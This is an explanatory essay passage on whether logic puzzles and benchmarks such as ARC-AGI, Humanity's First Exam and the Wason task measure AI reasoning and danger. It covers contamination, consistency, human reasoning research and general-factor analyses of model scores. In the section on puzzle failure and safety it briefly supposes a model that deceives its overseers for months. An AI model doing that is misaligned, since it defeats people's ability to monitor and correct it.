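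### Puzzles that models may have seen

A high score is good evidence of reasoning only if the model did not already know the answers. Shojaee and colleagues compared results on the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, an American mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 exams, which suggests that they were easier, but the models did worse. One explanation is that the 2024 questions were in the training data.

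Keeping test questions secret prevents this kind of memorisation, but a model can also learn from close imitations. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning and repeat the process millions of times. Eventually a secret puzzle is likely to resemble something in the training data. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this has happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether or not developers intended it.

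Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colour each number stood for. The model still correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. It had evidently learned a good deal from ARC material, though this doesn't show that it had memorised any particular solution.

Competition entries show how far a system can get by specialising. The 2025 winner scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 with a small model trained on artificial puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 per cent a year later, and that the best reached 91.25 per cent with a system that runs offline. That is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's score, although the two figures come from different sets of puzzles. A high score from a system built for the contest is no reason to think that it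 can also write software or hold a persuasive conversation, so interpreting an ARC score requires knowing how the system was made.

ARC-AGI-3 is better protected, because its designers required each game to differ from the others and from existing video games. But anyone can play some of the games online, so developers could train models on imitations of them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, was impressed by GPT-6 Astra's results. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects the model to do better on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended real-world tasks.

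### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is designed to measure robustness. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. To score on consistency, a model has to be right across the variants and across repeated attempts.

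The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistency, the five averaged 86 per cent, and the best scored 92.4 per cent. When one success in a group was enough, all five scored 100 per cent. They clearly had the abilities the questions called for but didn't use them every time.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes two kinds of reliability familiar to psychologists. Test-retest reliability is agreement between repeated runs of the same test, and parallel-forms reliability is agreement between versions that should be equivalent. The paper points out that a benchmark with unstable results can't predict behaviour even within its own narrow setting. Inconsistent results on a puzzle therefore count against the puzzle as a test as well as against the model. A single success or failure is weak evidence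 for any conclusion about risk.

Independent errors alone would explain most of the drop from about 97 to 86 per cent. As with the ten additions in a row, a model that gets each question right 97 per cent of the time would get all four right 0.97⁴, or about 89 per cent, of the time.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and they wanted failures that would look absurd. The questions are therefore not a fair sample of easy tasks, and the results don't mean that leading models fail 3 per cent of all simple questions.

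Most of the wrong answers, 73 per cent, also came from errors in visual perception rather than logic, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. A model that miscounts the mugs in a picture may still have reasoned correctly from the wrong count.

### From puzzle failure to safety

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues cite, among the press reactions to Apple's paper, a *Wall Street Journal* column by Christopher Mims headlined "Why Superintelligent AI Isn't Taking Over Anytime Soon". An argument that goes all the way from puzzles to safety needs three premises:

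1. A model can be seriously dangerous only if it reasons soundly.
2. A model that fails simple puzzles does not reason soundly.
3. Today's models fail simple puzzles.

If a model must reason soundly to be seriously dangerous, if a model that fails simple puzzles does not reason soundly, and if today's models fail simple puzzles, then today's models are not seriously dangerous. This argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

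A model probably doesn't need sound reasoning to be dangerous. An attacker needs reasoning that is good enough for the task, and often needs to succeed only once. Someone using a model to look for a weakness in a computer system can discard a hundred bad ideas and keep the one that works, so the best of many attempts matters more than the average one. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. That same month, according to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The models in the incident may not have been the ones on the leaderboard, but a low puzzle score clearly did not guarantee that OpenAI's models of that period were harmless.

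Poor reasoning can itself be dangerous. If a hospital or power company relies on a model that is nearly always right, its rare mistakes may do more damage than those of a model nobody trusts. The premise that a model must reason reliably to be dangerous is most plausible for one that would have to deceive its overseers for months, because one slip could give it away.

Failing a puzzle is also weak evidence that a model's reasoning is unsound. Models have failed because a puzzle was impossible, because they misread a picture, or because the test set-up discarded their earlier reasoning. We expect a person who fails an easy puzzle to fail harder ones, but we can't assume the same of an AI system. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on ARC, describes research in which people and AI systems found different puzzles hard, and takes this as a sign that the systems rely on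 surface features. Even if they do, that is no reason to expect a model that fails an easy puzzle to fail at harder and more useful tasks.

Shojaee and colleagues made a similar inference, asking how a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code or coordinate several tools. Models later did both, and by early 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which tends to be skeptical of language models, was crediting improved reasoning for the commercial success of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

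The claim that today's models fail simple puzzles needs to be rechecked with every release. Models failed ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, but within 18 months the best systems no longer did. The same happened with ARC-AGI-3 within eight months of March 2026. A safety argument that relies on models failing a puzzle can therefore be out of date before a company has finished deploying the next model.

Sceptics can reply that their case doesn't depend on any one puzzle, because new tests keep finding that models are inconsistent on easy items. Someone who understands how to move seven disks can move eight, given patience, and someone who can count the mugs in one picture can count them in the next. A system without that consistency is limited, however good its best performance, and the limit matters most when it has to work for a long time with nobody to catch its mistakes, because small errors compound.

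This reply is largely right, and Kelly and colleagues' results support it, but it doesn't establish that models are safe. Unreliability makes a model less able to carry out long, delicate plans on its own, but it protects much less against misuse by people who can check the model's work and try again. Engineers can also reduce unreliability, as Meyerson and colleagues did by voting among model outputs, at least where a task divides into small steps and the errors are mostly independent. Marcus, who has pressed the point about robustness for years, is not reassured by it. He writes that not knowing how GPT-6 Astra works makes him less confident about what it can do and what new risks it may bring, and he doubts that the world is ready.

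## Logical reasoning in human intelligence

People are inconsistent at logic too. Most university students fail the Wason selection task, a four-card logic puzzle, but that doesn't mean they can't run a business or commit fraud. Psychologists have studied human reasoning for over a century, so we know much more about how logic relates to other abilities in people than in machines.

### Four cards and a rule

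The psychologist Peter Wason devised the puzzle in the 1960s. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Which cards does the solver need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

Only a card with an A on one side and a number other than 3 on the other would break the rule. The solver therefore has to turn over the A, which might have a 5 on its back, and the 7, which might have an A. The D can't break the rule, because the rule is only about As. The 3 can't break it either, because an A on its back would fit the rule and any other letter would be irrelevant.

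The statement *p* → *q* ("if *p*, then *q*") is equivalent to ¬*q* → ¬*p*, so a card without a 3 must not have an A. Most people turn the A and then either stop or also turn the 3, as if the rule were *q* → *p*. Only five of Wason's first 128 students chose the right pair, according to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*. Evans, in *In two minds*, puts the usual success rate at 10 to 20 per cent.

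The puzzle is much easier with a different story. In Griggs and Cox's version, people imagined they were police officers checking a bar for under-age drinkers. The cards read "drinking beer", "drinking coke", "22 years of age" and "16 years of age", and the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. About 75 per cent correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, who correspond to the A and the 7.

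*The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined 228 experiments. The table shows what people chose in abstract tasks, everyday tasks (such as one with a rule about destinations and means of transport), and tasks about what people are allowed to do. It labels their choices with the letters and numbers above.

| Kind of rule | Experiments | A only | A and 3 | A, 3 and 7 | A and 7 (correct) |
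|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 104 | 36% | 39% | 5% | 19% |
| Everyday | 44 | 23% | 37% | 11% | 29% |
| Permission or duty | 80 | 13% | 19% | 4% | 64% |

The percentages leave out anyone who made a less common choice, so the true success rates are lower. Familiar content can't explain the whole improvement, because the drinking task also changes the question. Participants look for people breaking a rule instead of testing whether a rule is true. With an everyday rule and the original question, the success rate rises by only ten points.

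Even a correct answer may involve little reasoning. Suppose the rule becomes "if there is an A on one side, there is not a 3 on the other". The correct cards are then the A and the 3, and people tend to choose them. Evans attributes this to matching bias, a tendency to pick whatever the rule mentions. Someone who doesn't understand the logic can therefore pass this version, much as a language model can solve a puzzle by remembering the answer.

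### When a conclusion is believable

*On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) tested whether students could judge an argument's validity without being swayed by how plausible its conclusion was. One argument had the premises that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap, and the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. If the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, both premises could hold and the conclusion would be false.

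Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" in the premises makes the argument valid. The same swap in the conclusion produces "some cigarettes are not addictive," which is unbelievable. Evans and colleagues could therefore vary validity and believability separately. The table shows how often students accepted each kind of conclusion as following from the premises.

| Experiment | Students | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
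|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 | 64 | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 | 32 | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |
| Average, weighted by students | 120 | 89% | 56% | 71% | 10% |

Logic had some influence, since students accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones overall. But in every experiment they accepted more invalid arguments with believable conclusions than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. In the third experiment, the instructions stressed twice that students should say yes only if the conclusion followed from the passage. They still accepted two-thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

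*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and found that believable conclusions made people readier to answer "valid", but did not generally make them worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. For three decades, psychologists had built theories on the idea that people reason better when they disbelieve a conclusion, perhaps because they check it harder. The results had seemed to support that idea, but a person's error rate on such a test depends partly on how willing they are to answer "valid", so two people who can tell valid from invalid equally well may get different scores.

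In 2024, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reported that the content of syllogisms and Wason tasks influenced language models' answers much as it influences people's.

### Four theories of human reasoning

How much logic tests matter depends on how people reason. In *The Psychology of Proof* (1994), Lance Rips argues that everyone is born with an extensive set of deductive rules, and that these rules are central to many other mental activities. If so, a logic test measures something fundamental to human thought.

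On this view, some inferences are harder because they take more steps. From "if there is an A, there is a 3" and "there is an A", one rule gives "there is a 3". To get from the same conditional and "there is no 3" to "there is no A", the reasoner has to suppose that there is an A, deduce that there is a 3, notice the contradiction and reject the supposition. Mercier and Sperber report in *Why do humans reason?* that about 40 per cent of people fail to draw the second inference. But rules that ignore content can't by themselves explain why the drinking version of Wason's puzzle is so much easier.

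Philip Johnson-Laird has long argued that people instead imagine possibilities, which he calls mental models. "Pat visited England or Italy, or both" gives three possibilities: England alone, Italy alone, and both. A conclusion seems to follow if it holds in every possibility the person thinks of, and people make mistakes when they overlook one. In Wason's puzzle, people first imagine a card with an A and a 3, so they don't think of the 7 unless they then consider what would make the rule false.

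*Logic, probability, and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, Khemlani and Goodwin, 2015) uses an example about a gun to illustrate the weakness of standard logic as a theory of everyday thought. A person believes that if someone pulled the trigger, the gun fired, and then learns that someone pulled the trigger but the gun did not fire. These premises contradict each other, and in standard logic a contradiction entails every conclusion. Most people instead give up a premise and look for an explanation, such as that someone had removed the bullets. This is abduction, and deduction alone would not produce the explanation.

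Ragni and colleagues found that people's choice of one card in Wason's puzzle depends on which others they choose, which rules out several theories that treat the choices as independent. Of the two remaining theories they could test numerically, the one based on mental models fitted the data better. Johnson-Laird helped devise that theory and run the comparison, so the comparison was not neutral.

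Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argue that people are mostly estimating probabilities, and that the usual answer to Wason's puzzle is a sensible way to gather evidence. They measure the value of turning a card by how much uncertainty it is expected to remove. Suppose one card in ten has an A and two in ten have a 3. If the rule is true, half the cards with a 3 have an A. If letters and numbers are unrelated, only a tenth do. Turning a 3 therefore helps to decide between these hypotheses. Cards without a 3 never have an A if the rule is true, and only a tenth do if letters and numbers are unrelated, so turning one will usually reveal no A either way.

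The expected gain from a card is

*I* = *H*(before) − average *H*(after),

where *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* is the uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, measured in bits. If both hypotheses start out equally likely, the A is worth about 0.61 bits, the 3 about 0.15, the 7 about 0.05 and the D about 0.01. That is the order in which people favour the cards. The theory works best when As and 3s are rare, as ravens and black things are rare among all objects. Its weak point is that Wason's rule is about the four cards on the table. With only four cards, a solver can settle the matter by turning the right two, and has no need to sample from a larger pack.

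Mercier and Sperber propose that reasoning evolved mainly for argument, to persuade others and judge what they say. If so, people should reason better in a debate than alone. In experiments with Wason's puzzle, success rose from about 10 per cent for individuals to 80 per cent for groups. If one person in ten can solve the puzzle, a group of five has only a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including a solver. Some groups must therefore have worked out an answer that no member had at the start, and Mercier and Sperber report that this often happens. In transcripts, members usually changed their minds only after hearing a convincing argument.

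This theory most strongly supports a link between reasoning and persuasion, because it describes them as two uses of one ability. But that ability includes finding arguments that work on a particular listener, which a syllogism test doesn't measure. Mercier and Sperber also expect people to look mainly for arguments that support their own side, which helps in a dispute but makes a logic test harder.

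Some of these theories are compatible. *Are There Two Kinds of Reasoners?* argues that some people habitually look for counterexamples while others estimate likelihoods. Psychologists have not settled the matter, but in most of these theories formal deduction is one part of human reasoning, and often not the part that produces the answer.

### The general factor and its branches

Whatever the mechanism, people differ in how well they reason, and those differences go along with others. People who do well on a test of vocabulary tend to do well on tests of memory, arithmetic and mental rotation. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, *g*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many different tests. In its simplest form, a person's standardised score on test *j* is

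*x*ⱼ = λⱼ*g* + *e*ⱼ,

where λⱼ is the test's loading on the general factor and *e*ⱼ is everything specific to that test, including luck. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. If reasoning has a loading of 0.8 and vocabulary 0.7, they correlate at 0.56.

Some tests correlate more closely with each other than a single factor would predict. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which guides the design of most major intelligence tests, therefore has three levels (Fourati, 2025, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*). The top level is the general factor, the second contains broad abilities such as fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, memory and processing speed, and the third contains dozens of narrow abilities. Deduction and induction are narrow abilities within fluid reasoning, which means solving new problems without relying on learned procedures.

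The best-known tests of fluid reasoning are matrix tests, which show a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing. Suppose the top row has one, two and three circles, the middle row has one, two and three squares, and the bottom row starts with one triangle and two triangles. The missing figure is presumably three triangles. To work that out, the solver has to guess that each row keeps the same shape and adds one at each step. Applying that rule is deduction, but finding the rule is usually the hard part. Matrix tests are therefore mainly inductive, like the early ARC-AGI puzzles, and their success at predicting other abilities is not evidence that deduction in particular predicts them.

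Skill at deduction correlates with intelligence. Johnson-Laird and colleagues note that it varies greatly between people and correlates with working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information for a short time. But the correlation with intelligence can be modest on a single task, and Mercier and Sperber cite a figure of 0.33 between general intelligence and success on Wason's puzzle.

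Keith Stanovich and Richard West compared the scores of people who solved Wason's puzzle and people who didn't on the SAT, the American college-admission test, and found a much larger gap for the abstract version of the puzzle than for a realistic one. Evans concludes that able people stand out for their skill at abstract thinking and following instructions, rather than for logical reasoning as such. They also do better on problems in statistics and decision-making, and find it easier to set aside what they already know when the task requires it.

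### "A Definition of AGI"

In October 2025, a large group of AI researchers and the psychologist Kevin McGrew used the same model of human abilities to define human-level AI. In *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper divides these abilities into ten domains worth 10 per cent each, so a system that passes every test scores 100 per cent.

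| Domain (each worth 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
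| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Deduction is part of on-the-spot reasoning and counts for 2 per cent of the total. Induction counts for 4 per cent, theory of mind (working out what others believe, want or know) for 2, and planning and adaptation for 1 each. OpenAI's GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and no marks for adaptation. In the adaptation test, the solver must sort cards by an unstated rule and is told only whether each choice was right.

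A model that gets full marks here roughly matches an educated adult on short problems. One deduction question describes who knows whom among a few friends. Everyone who knows Jack has a master's degree, everyone who knows Ms Lin is from Shanghai, and the model has to work out who fits both descriptions. In the example planning question, it has to plan a two-week trip to three cities with fixed lengths of stay and only certain direct flights. A model can solve both without carrying out a plan in the world.

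Newer models have overtaken GPT-5, so its 57 per cent does not measure current AI. GPT-6 Astra's results on the games in ARC-AGI-3, where the solver also has to learn unstated rules from feedback, suggest that adaptation at least has improved greatly. GPT-5's profile is still useful because the model reasoned as well as an educated adult on the deduction items but scored zero for storing long-term memories. Ordinary intelligence tests are not designed to detect that combination.

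Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten domains equally to reward breadth, so the 2 per cent weight for deduction is not a finding that deduction barely matters. They say that the score is not a direct predictor of automation, and they didn't estimate how much each ability contributes to research, persuasion, autonomous work or risk.

Adding up the domains also assumes that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A system that could not deduce at all could still score 98 per cent, even if it failed every job that needs a valid inference. Fourati's alternative replaces the ordinary average with

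*M*ₚ = ((1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢᵖ)^(1/*p*),

where *s*ᵢ is the score in domain *i*, and *n* is the number of domains. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as *p* falls, weak domains count for more. When Fourati averages the result over values of *p* from −1 to 1, GPT-5's score drops from 58 per cent, the ordinary average in that analysis, to 24.

That exact figure should not be relied on much, because it depends partly on how zeros are handled. A single score of zero would make the whole result zero for every *p* at or below zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the choice of number affects the result. The objection to simple averaging is still sound. In a chain of tasks where each step depends on the one before, the weakest necessary ability can decide the outcome, and a fixed weight, whether 2 per cent or any other, would not show whether that ability is deduction.

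### What ability tests predict

Ability tests predict job performance, not only scores on other tests. Employers have used them to choose staff for a century, which has produced a lot of evidence on how well they predict performance. In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998), Frank Schmidt and John Hunter combined this research and estimated that general mental ability correlates with job performance at 0.51. For years, psychologists treated ability tests as one of the best ways to choose workers.

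Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022). The dispute is mainly about a statistical correction. A company can measure job performance only for the people it hired. If it hired them for their high test scores, their scores vary less than the applicants' did, so the correlation between scores and performance is lower among them than it would be among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust it upwards. But many studies tested existing employees who had not been hired using that test, so the range of their scores had narrowed much less. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier researchers had often corrected for a narrowing that was small or absent.

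If scores and performance both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.51 means that a worker with an above-average score has about a 67 per cent chance of performing above average. At 0.31 the chance is about 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Sackett and colleagues found that structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, predicted performance better than general ability did, with a correlation of 0.42. General ability therefore helps predict how well someone will do a job, but much of job performance depends on other things. Tests of general ability also mix verbal, numerical and reasoning questions, and a test of logic alone might predict performance less well.

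The evidence is stronger for research. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) followed 1,586 Americans for more than 25 years. All had scored in the top 1 per cent for their age on the mathematics section of the SAT by the age of 13. Even within this group, higher scorers were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication as adults. This held among people with the same level of degree, so admission to graduate school does not fully explain the difference.

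These results count against the popular idea that, above some threshold, more ability makes no difference to achievement. They are some of the best human evidence for treating a reasoning score as a sign of research ability. However, the score comes from a mathematics test, and someone who is good at mathematics at 13 may also be more interested in science and spend more time on it. An earlier study by the same team, *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences* (2007), found that people whose mathematics scores were high compared with their verbal scores leaned towards scientific and technical achievement, while those with the opposite pattern leaned towards the humanities and writing.

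Some weaknesses in thinking are almost unrelated to intelligence. Stanovich and West gave American students information about a car that was unusually dangerous to other drivers. The students were more willing to ban a German car from American roads than to ban an equally dangerous American car from German roads, and those with higher ability showed about as much bias as the rest. Mercier and Sperber cite this line of research as evidence that everyone favours their own side to some degree, regardless of general intelligence.

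The evidence on belief bias is less clear. Evans reports that abler people are better at choosing logic over belief when the two conflict. Other experimenters have found that people with more working memory and fluid intelligence reason better overall but are swayed by believable conclusions as much as others are. A high score on a reasoning test therefore shows that someone can reason well when asked to, but it is weaker evidence that they will reason fairly about a question in which they have a stake, which good research also requires.

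### Why the pattern may not carry over to machines

A correlation between abilities found among people may not hold for machines. For example, an employer could choose clerks fairly well by testing their mental arithmetic, because people who calculate quickly also tend to learn a filing system quickly. A pocket calculator would outscore them all on the same test, even though it can't learn a filing system.

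The correlation exists partly because genes, health, nutrition and schooling can raise or lower someone's vocabulary, memory and reasoning together. An arithmetic test can be short because the employer can assume that every applicant also has much that the test doesn't measure, such as working senses, years of experience with other people and a memory of what happened yesterday.

Rare injuries show how much that assumption matters. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison kept his reasoning ability and an above-average IQ, but he could form almost no lasting memories of new events and needed care for the rest of his life. A language model can have a similar profile without any injury, as GPT-5 did, because its developers build memory, vision and reasoning by different means and at different times.

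The processes behind a score can also differ. People with little working memory struggle with deduction because they have to keep several possibilities in mind. A language model can write the possibilities down, and a SAT solver stores them in a computer's memory, so neither is limited in the same way. Johnson-Laird and colleagues observe that deductive ability correlates with working memory, but they are describing people who reason mostly in their heads.

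People and AI models also differ in how much they can practice. Few people spend years on matrix puzzles, and someone who did would get a score that overstated their other abilities. AI developers can train a model on millions of such puzzles, and we can't tell from the human correlation whether this also improves the model's research or its understanding of people. The better performance of reasoning models on questions about other minds might suggest that training in reasoning transfers widely, but it need not transfer in the same proportions as schooling does in a child.

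It is reasonable to expect some of the correlation among human abilities to carry over to machines. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor could appear even if the mind consisted of many small, independent elements, as long as different tests drew on overlapping sets of them. Some of that overlap could come from the tasks themselves. For example, planning how to move money between accounts without exceeding any limit involves deduction whether a person or a program does it. Machines' abilities should correlate to the extent that people's do because tasks have parts in common, but the human data are no guide to machines where the correlation comes from people's shared biology and upbringing.

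Most leading language models also share a common background, since they learn from much of the same text, use similar designs and improve with more computing power. Researchers have found a general factor in their scores too, but its causes differ from those in humans, so its strength and the tests' loadings on it have to be measured among models. A loading depends on the population as well as the test. A reasoning test with a loading of 0.8 among schoolchildren, for example, could have a different one among models.

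## Whether one general ability lies behind models' scores

If one general ability determined how well a model did at everything, logic tests would be a good proxy for skill at persuasion, research and long-running work, even though they contain none of these. If a logic benchmark and a persuasion test both had loadings of 0.9 on a general factor, their scores would correlate at 0.81, even with no content in common. A company could then run a few hundred logic puzzles instead of a persuasion trial with human volunteers and get much the same ranking of models.

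The best case for logic as a proxy is that one general ability may lie behind models' scores. A logic test would then be an easy way to measure an ability that matters for every task, even if deduction itself plays no part in persuading people. Scores on different benchmarks do rise and fall together, but it is much less clear why.

### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks rank models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median across all pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. If scores follow bell curves, a model that beats another on one benchmark would also beat it on a second about three times in four.

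Epoch sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. (Epoch's methods note reverses these two figures, probably by mistake.) A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

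Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for the dimensions behind this agreement. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

The first component accounted for about half of the variance in models' scores. The benchmarks that contributed most to it all had positive weights of similar size, from 0.30 for the science benchmark GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. We would expect this pattern if one general capability affected every score.

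The second component was much smaller, and only just larger than random data of the same shape would produce. The table shows its largest weights.

| Benchmark | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | office work in a simulated firm | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | operating a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | operating a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
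| VideoMME | questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | predicting motion from a picture | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

A model that scores high on this component does better at agentic work, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than its general level would suggest. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". The component is small, but it matters to whether formal logic is a good proxy because it separates agentic work from mathematics, the skill in the table closest to formal logic.

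Epoch's method may also have made the first component look stronger than it is. Most models have no score on most benchmarks, so Epoch estimated each missing score from five similar cases. This makes a model's estimated scores resemble those of similar models, even where its real scores would have differed.

### What release dates can produce

Newer models tend to be better than older ones at almost everything, and Epoch AI warns that this inflates the correlations it finds between benchmark scores. For example, METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Nearly any test will rank models that far apart in the same order. Benchmarks that cover only recent models can more easily rank them differently.

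Release date alone could produce a correlation almost exactly equal to Epoch's median. If two scores each correlate with release date at 0.85 and are otherwise unrelated, they will still correlate with each other at 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72.

Statisticians remove the influence of a third variable with a partial correlation. If *r* is the correlation between two scores, and *u* and *v* are their correlations with release date, the correlation that remains after allowing for date is

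(*r* − *uv*) / √((1 − *u*²)(1 − *v*²)).

With *r* = 0.73 and *u* = *v* = 0.85, this is 0.0075/0.2775, or about 0.03. Almost none of the agreement between the benchmarks would remain. But the 0.85 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Assumed correlation of each score with date | Correlation that date alone would produce | What remains of 0.73 after allowing for date |
|---|---|---|
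| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.73 is therefore compatible with either a strong general ability or almost none. To tell which is right, researchers would have to measure how closely models' scores follow their release dates.

### Allowing for date and size

Researchers had reported a general factor in models' scores before Epoch did. A 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues covered only 29 models. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. They preferred to call it general achievement, because the scores seemed to reflect acquired knowledge more than fluid reasoning.

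Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured the effect of release dates directly, using published scores for models released between 2019 and 2025. Release date explained from 47 per cent of the variance in scores (on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics) to 72 per cent (on GPQA Diamond). Those figures correspond to correlations of 0.69 and 0.85, so the assumed correlation of 0.85 is at the top of Krakauer's range.

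Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and recorded how far each model was above or below it. Only 19 models had scores on all five main benchmarks. Among these, models that scored above the line on one benchmark tended to do so on the others. Adjusting for date lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share of the variance from 90 to 77 per cent, so dates explain some of the agreement between benchmarks in this sample, but not most of it.

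These shares look far higher than Epoch's "about half", but they are not comparable. If *K* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component's share is

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*.

If every pair of benchmarks correlates at *r* = 0.5, the first principal component explains 60 per cent of the variance in scores for five benchmarks and 52 per cent for thirty. A small set of tests will therefore give a large first component even when the correlations between them are moderate.

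The general factor may also be getting weaker. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance in scores among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer acknowledges that the later group, with only four models, is too small to confirm a change. A weaker factor would make sense, though, if developers had begun to train for reasoning separately from general knowledge.

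Model size, as well as release date, could explain why models that do well on one task tend to do well on others. A company may release a large model and a small one on the same day, and the small one will usually be worse at everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined this with 4,395 models from a public leaderboard, all tested on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after controlling for each model's number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

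One of the tasks, Web of Lies, asks who is telling the truth and who is lying, as in knights-and-knaves puzzles. Model size explained only 12 per cent of the variation in scores on it, the least of all 19 tasks. Its correlation with a task about sports was 0.11, so this formal puzzle was a very poor guide to at least one other ability. However, Web of Lies has yes-or-no answers, so lucky guesses by weak models may have hidden a closer relationship.

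Kearns concludes that the general factor largely reflects model size. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks shared. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes model size and uses S-shaped curves instead of straight lines, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent.

But a version that used the curves but left out model size split the variance almost identically, into 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The change of curve, rather than the information about size, therefore seems to have broken up the single factor. After Kearns adjusted the scores for size, the first component still accounted for about 49 per cent of the variance, down from 62.

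Whether to adjust for size or date is also debatable. If larger models are better at everything, then size is one of the causes of general ability, and subtracting its effect removes part of what we wanted to measure. Which correlation to use depends on which models we are comparing. For a model from 2023 and one from 2026, the full correlation is relevant, and a logic test will probably identify the more dangerous one, though the release date would too. For two models of similar size released in the same month, only the correlation that remains after the adjustment is useful.

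### Two explanations for the general factor

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise or lower that ability, and raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers must improve each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers have the money to train for all of them.

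AI ability has at times looked narrow and at times general. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Later, language models trained only to predict ordinary text overtook specialised programs on one language task after another.

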